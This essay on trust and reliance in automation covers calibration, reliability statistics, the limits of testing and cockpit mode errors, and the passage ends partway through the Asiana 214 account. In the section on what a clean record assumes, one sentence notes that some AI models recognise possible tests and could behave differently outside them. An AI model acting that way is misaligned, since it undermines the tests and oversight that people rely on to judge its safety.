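# Trust, predictability and the need to understand automation when one person works with one machine

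## What trust, reliance and understanding mean between an operator and a machine

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It concerns whether to leave a task to a machine, a choice that operators make many times a day, usually without knowing much about how the machine works. A pilot who flies alone with an autopilot faces this choice throughout a flight. The pilot sets an altitude and a heading, and the autopilot moves the controls to hold them. The pilot can then leave the flying to the autopilot and turn to the radio and the weather, keep watching the instruments, or switch the autopilot off and fly by hand. Flying by hand uses up the attention that the autopilot frees, and close watching uses up much of it. Leaving the autopilot alone frees the most attention, but the pilot may notice a fault late.

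Pairs like this are already common in small aircraft. In *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) studied how safety would change if large airliners also flew with one pilot (single-pilot operations, or SiPOs). They note that European rules require a lone commercial pilot flying on instruments to have an autopilot that can hold at least altitude and heading.

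On an airliner the two pilots check each other's work. A lone pilot has nobody to do this and is the only person checking the autopilot. Rutten and colleagues expect that equipment could take over some of the checks. For the rest, pilots would have to check their own work, and the lapse that caused an error can also keep them from noticing it. The report cites American accident data from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated in flight. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Incapacitation is a different problem from trusting a machine too much, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a second pilot can help. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which commissioned the work, concluded that with current cockpits, one pilot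 at the controls in cruise cannot be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two. It listed cross-checks among the main concerns.

The person in the pair is also usually responsible for the result. The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) gives the pilot in command direct responsibility for the operation of the aircraft and final authority over it, with no exception for when the autopilot is flying. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports that the US Department of Defense's AI ethics principles similarly hold people responsible for the outcomes of AI systems in and out of combat.

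This responsibility may change how people delegate. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to hand over control when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, reports one explanation, which is that operators may feel they have final responsibility when they work with a machine but share it when they work with a person.

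### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore applies only when the operator doesn't know whether the machine will succeed and has something to lose if it fails. It also depends on the goal, because the same machine can deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a highly lethal military drone, which a regular army unit at war might find very trustworthy and a peacekeeping force might find useless or worse.

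Reliance means leaving the task to the machine. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a pilot believes that the autopilot has held altitude on every recent flight, feels confident in it, intends to use it and switches it on. The sequence can break at any step. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to set it up, or may have little confidence in it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do.

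The other definition of trust that researchers cite most, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, connect the two definitions using the example of a car navigation system. A driver may sincerely praise its rush-hour routes and still stay on the usual road. On their account, the driver forms an intention by weighing confidence in the machine against the expected result of doing without it. This distinction matters when reading experiments, because a questionnaire about confidence measures trust, while a count of how often people switch the machine on measures reliance, and either can change without the other.

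People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance *misuse*, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and called neglect or underuse *disuse*. They used a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left working in it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and gave up much of the benefit.

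Disuse often starts with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley trace to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that an alarm detects every fault but also sounds on 2 percent of the flights without one. Over 1,000 flights, the crew will hear about 20 false alarms and one real one. A pilot who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21 but will miss the real fault.

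### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. An example of a machine that inspects welds, again with invented numbers, illustrates all three.

**Calibration** is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches its capability. If the machine judges 90 welds in 100 correctly, an inspector who expects 90 is well calibrated, one who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 distrusts it. Whether poor calibration does harm depends on how well the inspector would do without the machine. If both miscalibrated inspectors get 80 in 100 right by eye, the distrustful one will do the job by eye and misjudge ten more welds in every hundred than the machine would, which is disuse. The overtrusting one will rightly hand the job over, but may check the machine's work less. If the overtrusting inspector could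 get 95 right by eye, handing the job over would lead to five more misjudged welds in every hundred, which is misuse.

Wisniewski and colleagues also object to definitions of appropriate trust based only on calibration. A person can judge the machine accurately and still make the wrong choice about using it, because they misjudge their own skill or are unusually averse to risk. The researchers judge the choice by the person's real prospects with and without the machine. One bad outcome therefore proves little, since a machine that is right 90 times in 100 will still fail ten times for an operator who had good reason to use it.

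**Resolution** is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three inspection machines get 60, 75 and 90 welds in 100 right, and an inspector expects 73, 75 and 77. The average expectation is correct, but the inspector expects a gap of only 4 points between the best and worst machines when the real gap is 30. The inspector will therefore rely on the worst machine almost as heavily as on the best.

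**Specificity** is whether trust attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. Suppose the machine detects cracks correctly 98 times in 100 and air pockets 80 times in 100, and makes nine crack checks for every air-pocket check. Its overall score is then about 96. An inspector who expects 96 on both tasks is right about the overall score but 16 points too high on air pockets. Lee and See would say that this inspector's trust has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. If the machine scores 95 with a clean lens and 70 during the last fifth of the shift, when dust has settled on the lens, its daily average is 90. An inspector who expects 90 all day is 5 points too low while the lens is clean and 20 points too high once it is dusty.

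Being generally wary of automation does not necessarily make people better at detecting its failures. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. This is a single study, and Lee and See call the result unexpected. They suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but leave the question to further research.

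### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort an operator's grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) applies this scheme to workplace machines, including a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse. The table adapts that example.

| Basis | What it concerns | Why a worker might trust the robot | Counterpart between people |
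|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, now and in the past | It has enough control to move without hitting anyone | Ability |
| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | It has accurate collision detection | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Its designers meant it to work without harming people | Benevolence |

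The last column comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust in other people. Lee and See fitted the same three headings to earlier accounts, including those of Barber and of Rempel and colleagues on trust between people. The fit is loosest for purpose, because a colleague can be benevolent but a machine has no intentions of its own, only those its designers built into it. Lucas and colleagues add that workers tend to assume good intentions behind a machine, even where its designers never considered the workers' safety.

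Operators also use one basis for trust to draw conclusions about another. A year without collisions suggests that the robot's methods are sound, and an operator who knows those methods can guess how the robot will perform in a kind of aisle where it hasn't been tried. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with only one basis is fragile, and Lee and See think this may explain why trust in automation sometimes survives failures and sometimes collapses.

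Predictability is hard to place in the scheme. Lee and See count it, along with reliability, as part of performance, but they put the "predictability" in one older account of trust under process. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, likens predictability to understandability, reasoning that users who understand how a machine works can predict its actions. That is plausible, but it does not show that users must understand a machine to predict what it will do.

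### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Operators use a mental model, a working picture of the machine in their heads, to predict what it will do. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how engineers and psychologists used the term. They defined a mental model by its function, as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and present state, and predict its future states. They admitted that this definition comes close to "knowledge" in general, so the concept might add little. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. In four studies that did this, people's models differed systematically from the true model of the system. An operator's model can be wrong in places and still be good enough to work with.

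Rouse and Morris separate knowing what a system is doing from knowing how it operates and why it exists. A slightly different division is more useful for an operator deciding whether to rely on a machine, such as the autopilot of a climbing aircraft.

- **What it will do.** The pilot knows that the aircraft will level off at 8,000 feet.
- **Why it does it.** The pilot knows that it will level off there because 8,000 is the selected altitude and the autopilot is in a mode that captures it.
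- **How it works inside.** The pilot knows how the software turns sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces.

The "why" in this list is the reason for a particular action, whereas purpose in Lee and See's sense is the reason the designers built the machine. Authors do not always distinguish these. Sheridan's "understandability" covers both how and why a machine does what it is doing, while "explication of intent", a separate item on Sheridan's list, covers what it will do next.

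A person can know what a machine will do without knowing how it works inside. Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier driving a truck in a convoy of partly unmanned vehicles, who needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. They propose that engineers build in a way to ask "what if" questions and get answers in the operator's own language, which a driver can use without studying the software. Sheridan considers it essentially impossible to understand how large neural networks, the trained systems behind much of modern AI, arrive at a decision, so their operators have to rely on some other kind of knowledge.

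Wood draws a similar distinction using animals. Pet owners often trust their animal more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why it behaves as it does. Regular users of aircraft and tanks likewise learn to sense that something is wrong before they can say what. The comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because Wood concedes in a note that trust from familiarity may not lead directly to accurate prediction, which requires at least some technical knowledge.

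*Mental models*, an undated page from the University of California, Irvine, distinguishes functional models, which suit everyday use, from structural models, which suit breakdowns but are hard to acquire from use alone. A pilot who knows that the aircraft will level off at 8,000 feet has a functional model, which may give little guidance if the altitude sensor freezes.

People disagree about what an operator needs in order to rely on a machine, and there are three main positions. The first is that a proven record is enough, so an operator may rely on a machine that has performed well across enough relevant conditions without understanding how it works. The second is that the operator must understand the machine, because no record covers every situation and someone has to recognise the one it missed. The third is that the machine only needs to be predictable and correctable, meaning that the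 operator can tell in advance what it will do, including when it is likely to err, and can change what it is doing in time.

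## The case for relying on a proven machine without understanding it

Few operators could explain how the machines they depend on work, and Lee and See treat trust under these conditions as ordinary. They write that trust guides reliance when fully understanding a complex machine is impractical and the situation calls for responses that no fixed procedure covers. Trust also replaces supervision when nobody can watch the work directly. For example, a lone pilot who turns to the radio stops watching the altimeter for a moment and trusts the autopilot in the meantime.

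This explains how people cope with complex machines but does not show that they are right to rely on them. The Airbus pilots who failed to take over from their autopilot also trusted it instead of supervising it. Anyone who thinks a proven record is enough has to show that good past performance can justify reliance even when the operator does not know what produced it.

### From trusting people to trusting machines

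Wood's case for opaque AI systems in medicine and war starts from what people mean by trust. The researchers Malle and Ullman studied everyday words for trust and sorted them into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up *performance trust* and the last two *moral trust*. People mostly look for reliability and capability in machines, but look for all four qualities in each other.

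1. People are opaque to one another. Nobody can look into a colleague's mind and follow the process that leads to a decision, yet people trust colleagues in all four senses.
2. An opaque machine can earn much of the same trust in tests. Suppose a military AI system does what its designers intended under a great many test conditions. The tests show that it is capable, and each new condition it passes is further evidence that it is reliable. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear or many civilians might die, people could reasonably call it ethical, although Wood admits that the word fits a machine awkwardly.
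3. Trust therefore does not require transparency.

Wood adds that a machine's explanations cannot replace trust, because they help only an operator who already trusts them. A machine that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none.

The comparison with people shows that people can trust someone whose mind they cannot see into, but it does not show when such trust is justified, since people also trust swindlers. A colleague can also answer questions. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a doctor can probe the reasoning of another doctor they disagree with, but not that of an opaque system. However, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, cite work by Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions either and see no reason to hold machines to a higher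 standard.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, the tests. Wood is more cautious here than the conclusion suggests, and accepts that nobody can be completely confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment. Wood also assumes that any weapon in use is already predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects, as the laws of war require. That condition already rules out much of what worries people about opaque machines.

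### The operator as handler

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in high-stakes fields should see themselves as handlers, like a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. The dog is opaque to its handler and can disobey, but training makes it dependable at particular tasks, and the handler learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

Training also affects how an animal does a task. Wood compares a Labrador trained for hunting with one trained to help a person with impaired vision. Both fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog bolts for it with little regard for obstacles, while the service dog first makes sure its owner is safe. A record that only counted successful fetches would not show the difference.

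Handlers would start work long before a system went into use. They would take part in its training, learn what data it was trained on and what mistakes it made, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether it was safe to use, and they would be responsible for the results. Afterwards they would help technicians work out what had gone wrong.

Wood also describes where the comparison fails. One faulty AI program can run on many weapons at once. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, usually in a particular situation, whereas an AI system makes them because of programming errors, corrupted training data or electronic attack, and a single mistake may be a sign of a much wider fault. Handlers can also become too attached to a machine meant to be expendable. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

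A handler knows more about a machine than its record. Wood says that handlers do not need a mechanistic account of why a system does what it does, and that familiarity matters more than transparency. But Wood also says that they will not know when a system is liable to err unless they know what makes it "think" as it does. The concession that familiarity may not make a system predictable without some technical knowledge supports this. Handlers can do without seeing the machine's inner workings, but they need to know something about why it fails. An operator who buys a finished system and sees only its test results is not yet a handler in Wood's sense.

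### Reliability as a reason for belief

A more general defence is *process reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, someone can be justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable, even if they have no theory of arithmetic.

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek extended this idea to computer simulations and called it *computational reliabilism*. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A single success is not enough, since an unreliable process can be right by luck.

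Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine, using an imaginary system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Dose-AI's reliability can justify hospital staff in believing that a dose is right, even if none of them can follow the calculation. They argue that transparency would not remove the need for this kind of justification. Engineers typically make an opaque algorithm transparent by adding a second algorithm that shows which variables produced the result. The staff then need a reason to believe the second algorithm's output, and that algorithm may be just as opaque as the first.

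Staff also need some way to know that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence from Durán and Formanek:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of it, for example of a poor simplification.
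- **History.** Earlier systems and methods have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results.

A record of past success is only part of this evidence. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says that reliability also involves a machine's propensity to give true results. Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs and measured an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still holds that the network's results would not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial traits alone are no grounds for that belief. Developers can also produce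 high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully.

Durán compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move. An operator might answer that good predictions are enough for someone who only needs to know where a planet will be tonight, which is fair if tonight's sky is like those the astronomy has already predicted well. The face classifier is a harder case because its photographs might differ in some way unrelated to crime, and it would then not be accurate on other photographs. Durán doubts that its accuracy would hold up on a larger and more diverse set.

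Under computational reliabilism, the operator therefore doesn't need to understand the machine, but other people must still know a good deal about it to validate it and to judge whether the method makes sense for the task. A nurse who relies on dose-AI depends on their work, much as a patient depends on a doctor's training.

Even a justified belief may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors might accept its prediction but weigh the risks differently. One might give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

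Computational reliabilism suggests that a doctor who disagrees with a machine should defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but Hatherley objects that often nobody knows which that is. The machine may do better across the whole population but worse for patients in one town or with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats *complementarity*, where a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, as one sign that their joint results are reliable. A record of those joint results is probably more useful to an operator with one machine, although it helps less in deciding whom to believe when the two disagree.

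### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. In both cases, good evidence that the drug helped was reason enough to use it.

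London's argument is most persuasive where a plausible theory has misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than those who were not.

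The same reasoning applies to opaque software. If a system detects disease more accurately than the alternatives, choosing a simpler one will leave some patients undiagnosed. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice", partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. Even a very accurate system does not help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

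A well-known case shows what testing can miss. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Using the rankings to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that hospitals should use such a system only for the exact task on which they have tested it. This is a good rule, but to apply it, someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that predicting deaths under standard care and deciding who can safely go home are different tasks. That requires medical knowledge but no insight into the network.

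The precedent is weaker in one respect, because software can change with every update and earlier tests may not apply to the current version. Old trials of lithium still apply because the tablets contain the same compound from one year to the next.

### How long a record has to be

Statistics can make the idea of a proven record more exact. Suppose that a machine fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect another. The chance that it passes one use is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An operator who has seen *n* uses without a failure can then ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became very unlikely. Statisticians often take 5 percent as the cut-off:

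(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on a machine's failure rate with 95 percent confidence. After 300 uses without a failure, the bound is about 3/300, or 1 percent. A machine that fails on average once in 100 uses would complete 300 uses without a failure only about 5 percent of the time.

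The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the record, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be much lower. A machine that fails on average once in 200 uses would still complete 300 uses in a row without failing about 22 percent of the time, so a failure rate of one in 200 cannot be ruled out. A single failure in the 300 uses would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

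The table shows how quickly the demands grow for an operator who uses a machine 20 times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Uses needed without a failure | Time at 20 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | A day and a half |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 410 years |

Which row of the table an operator needs depends partly on the error rate of the alternative. If a human inspector misjudges 5 welds in 100, about 60 correct judgements in a row by a machine are enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that it is no worse. This is one of the best arguments for relying on records, because for many everyday tasks the machine only has to beat a fallible person, and one operator can collect the evidence in a few days.

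For machines that run continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If the failure rate is a constant *r* per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 0.05 when *t* ≈ 3/*r*. To rule out a rate worse than one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, testers would therefore need about three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would take some 340,000 years to complete those hours, and ten thousand machines would take about 34 years.

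### What testing cannot prove

Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to ask whether anyone could show that software met it. In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system on test, or 114,000 years with ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow.

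Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

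Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But independence is very hard to establish. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours instead, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

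Testing can work for systems that run slowly in use but much faster on the test bench. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day could reach Butler and Finelli's target in about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot speed up its tests this way.

Littlewood and Strigini examined similar kinds of evidence, along with the argument that a system is safe because its makers followed good engineering practice. Even combined, these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what real applications needed. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that runs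 and marks the tests is correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the figure for a newer British reactor design was once in a billion.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini did not set a fixed limit, although other authors often credit them with one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

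People still fly in these aircraft. Their confidence before an aircraft enters service has to rest partly on how engineers designed and checked the software, because tests alone cannot justify it. Pilots do not need to know this in detail, but for the most demanding uses, a machine counts as proven only if it has passed its tests and somebody understands how it works.

### What a clean record assumes

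The rule of three holds only if conditions stay the same. Hatherley describes how machine-learning systems perform worse when the data they are used on no longer match the data they were trained on. This can happen when a hospital changes the software that stores its patient records, when wealthier people move into the area and bring different patterns of disease, or when a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to be tested for a rare condition. A track record can also fail to carry over from one place to another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

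Conditions can vary within a single record too. Suppose 270 of an operator's 300 successful uses were easy cases and 30 were hard. The bound on the failure rate is 1 percent for the whole record but 3/30, or 10 percent, for the hard cases. An operator who applies the overall figure to a hard case will be far too confident.

The machine must also stay the same. Hatherley describes a diagnostic system that is updated between two patients with identical symptoms and histories and gives them different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be better, since adding training data can sometimes make a system less accurate overall. Hospitals that update their copies separately can end up with systems that give different answers for the same patient. Strictly speaking, every update that could affect the results sets *n* back to zero, unless someone can show that the old record still applies. Updates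 also disrupt what operators have learned to expect from a machine.

Someone must also notice the failures. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to determine whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. An operator working alone may have no independent way to check. If the operator unknowingly accepts ten wrong answers, they will count as successes, so poor checking will make the machine's record look better than it is.

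Finally, the tests have to resemble actual use, and the machine has to behave the same way in both. The second condition is harder to assume for some AI models of 2026, which often identify their situation as a possible test and could behave differently outside one.

### When a short record is enough

Most machines can do less harm than an airliner's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown system. Wood limits the handler proposal to fields such as medicine and war, and thinks that simple guidelines will often be enough where mistakes do little harm. Littlewood and Strigini say that regulators could set less strict requirements for some systems, at least early in their working lives. Society would then openly decide how much risk to accept, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

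The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much less proof a minor task needs. Suppose each use of a machine saves an amount *g* and each failure loses an amount *L*. Using the machine is worthwhile on average if *pL* is less than *g*, where *p* is the probability of failure. If the operator cautiously replaces *p* with its upper bound after *n* uses without a failure, 3/*n*, the record is long enough once *n* is greater than 3*L*/*g*. For example, if a program that transcribes meetings saves two minutes each time and a failure takes ten minutes to correct, the operator needs about 15 transcripts without a failure. If a failure took 1,000 hours to correct, the operator would need about 90,000.

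This calculation leaves out deaths and other losses that can't sensibly be measured in minutes. It also assumes that the operator will notice a failure in time to repair it, since an error in a transcript does little harm only if someone catches it before acting on it. A record on minor tasks does not by itself justify relying on the machine for more serious ones, because the conditions may differ.

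The harm a failure can do depends on the situation as well as on the machine. If an autopilot drifts off its selected altitude in clear air at 8,000 feet, the pilot will usually have time to notice and take over. In cloud and close to the ground, the same fault could kill everyone on board. A pilot could reasonably consider an autopilot's record long enough to rely on it for cruising but much too short to rely on it for landing.

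## The case that operators must understand the machine

An operator may know that a machine fails once in 1,000 uses and still not know whether it is failing now, because that figure is the same for every use, including the one that goes wrong. People who think operators must understand their machines start from this problem.

Bonnie Muir, whose doctoral work at the University of Toronto began the experimental study of trust in automation, argued in 1987 that trust starts with an accurate mental model of the machine, which lets the operator understand and predict what it will do. Sheridan argues from the operator's job. In *Automation*, he describes a person supervising an automatic system as planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from the experience. The machine's track record helps with planning, because it shows which tasks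 to give the machine, but it helps much less with monitoring, diagnosis and intervention.

To monitor an autopilot, a pilot needs to know what it should be doing. An aircraft climbing through 7,900 feet looks much the same whether or not the autopilot is about to level off at 8,000. A pilot who knows that the autopilot should already have begun to reduce the climb can notice that it hasn't before the aircraft overshoots.

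The pilot also needs to notice when the machine is operating outside the conditions its designers built it for. If most of an autopilot's failures happen when ice forms on the wings, an overall record made up mainly of easier flights will hide how often it fails in ice.

Sorting the airline's record by weather, as someone who prefers records might suggest, would work only if somebody already suspected that ice matters. It would not help with a condition the autopilot has never flown in.

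Operators also need to know what the machine is doing when they take over from it. If one wing holds more fuel than the other, an autopilot can keep the wings level by correcting constantly. A pilot who switches it off without knowing this will suddenly have to control an aircraft that rolls to one side.

A machine's good record can even make its failures harder to catch. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review of trust research for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes how the psychologist Neville Moray reanalysed an experiment that seemed to show complacent operators missing faults. Moray concluded that the operators had most probably behaved optimally. It is rational to check a very reliable machine less often, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some faults. Moray wanted designers to pay more attention to alarms, but his result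 also supports Muir and Sheridan, because operators who can make only a few checks need some idea of when a failure is likely.

Muir's own experiments support the argument less. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported two simulations of an industrial process in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This is evidence about what makes people trust a machine, but they may still need to understand it to use it well.

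The argument is also limited to machines that somebody has to supervise and may have to take over from. Sheridan's example of an exception is the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to shut it down. It has to act instantly and without an operator, so its reliability is critical and almost nothing else about it matters.

### Automation surprises and mode errors

Airline cockpits let researchers see what happens when operators only partly understand reliable automation. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Earl Wiener found that the new equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable. It reduced physical work but required more planning and monitoring, and it made new and more serious kinds of human error possible.

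Wiener reported that pilots kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Much of Wiener's evidence came from pilots' accounts. For the 1989 study *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener spent three years collecting the opinions and experiences of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines.

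The first of the three questions is about the machine's present state, which a pilot cannot learn in training and has to read from the instruments. The second is about the reason for an action, and the third is about what the machine will do next. None of them is about how the software works inside. The "why" question may be the hardest to answer, since even the experienced railway signallers whom Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied in *Understanding Is Key* seemed surer of what their system did than of why.

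In 1997 Sarter, Woods and Billings described *automation surprises*, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. A surprise begins when the crew think they have set the system up to do one thing but it is doing, or about to do, another. This can happen even when nothing is broken. *Understanding Autoflight* quotes a 1996 report in which a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said it frequently heard about such surprises.

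Many surprises involve *modes*, which are settings that change what the same action does. Someone who types a password with Caps Lock on, for example, presses the right keys but gets the wrong letters. This is a *mode error*, an action that would be correct in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. Unlike a keyboard, an aircraft's automation can also change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or the pilot moves a lever, so the crew may have to notice a change they did not request.

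Researchers have traced automation surprises to mistaken mental models, undetected sensor failures and displays that show too little information. Better understanding of the machine directly addresses only the first cause.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its summary, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes a mode error in detail.

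The pilot flying was a captain still in training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat. The autopilot steered the aircraft, and the autothrottle could move the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed. The crew were too high on the approach and needed to descend faster.

1. The pilot selected a mode called flight level change, meaning to descend more steeply. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides record that the pilot did not call out the change. The instructor, who was setting the flaps at about the same time, did not notice it.
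2. Flight level change takes the aircraft towards the altitude selected on the control panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the automation began a climb.
3. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. Neither the two pilots nor an observer in the cockpit noticed.
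5. The pilot pushed the nose down to get back to the correct path. Later, with the aircraft sinking too low, the pilot pulled the nose up and expected the autothrottle to add power. It stayed in HOLD, the engines stayed at idle and the speed kept falling.

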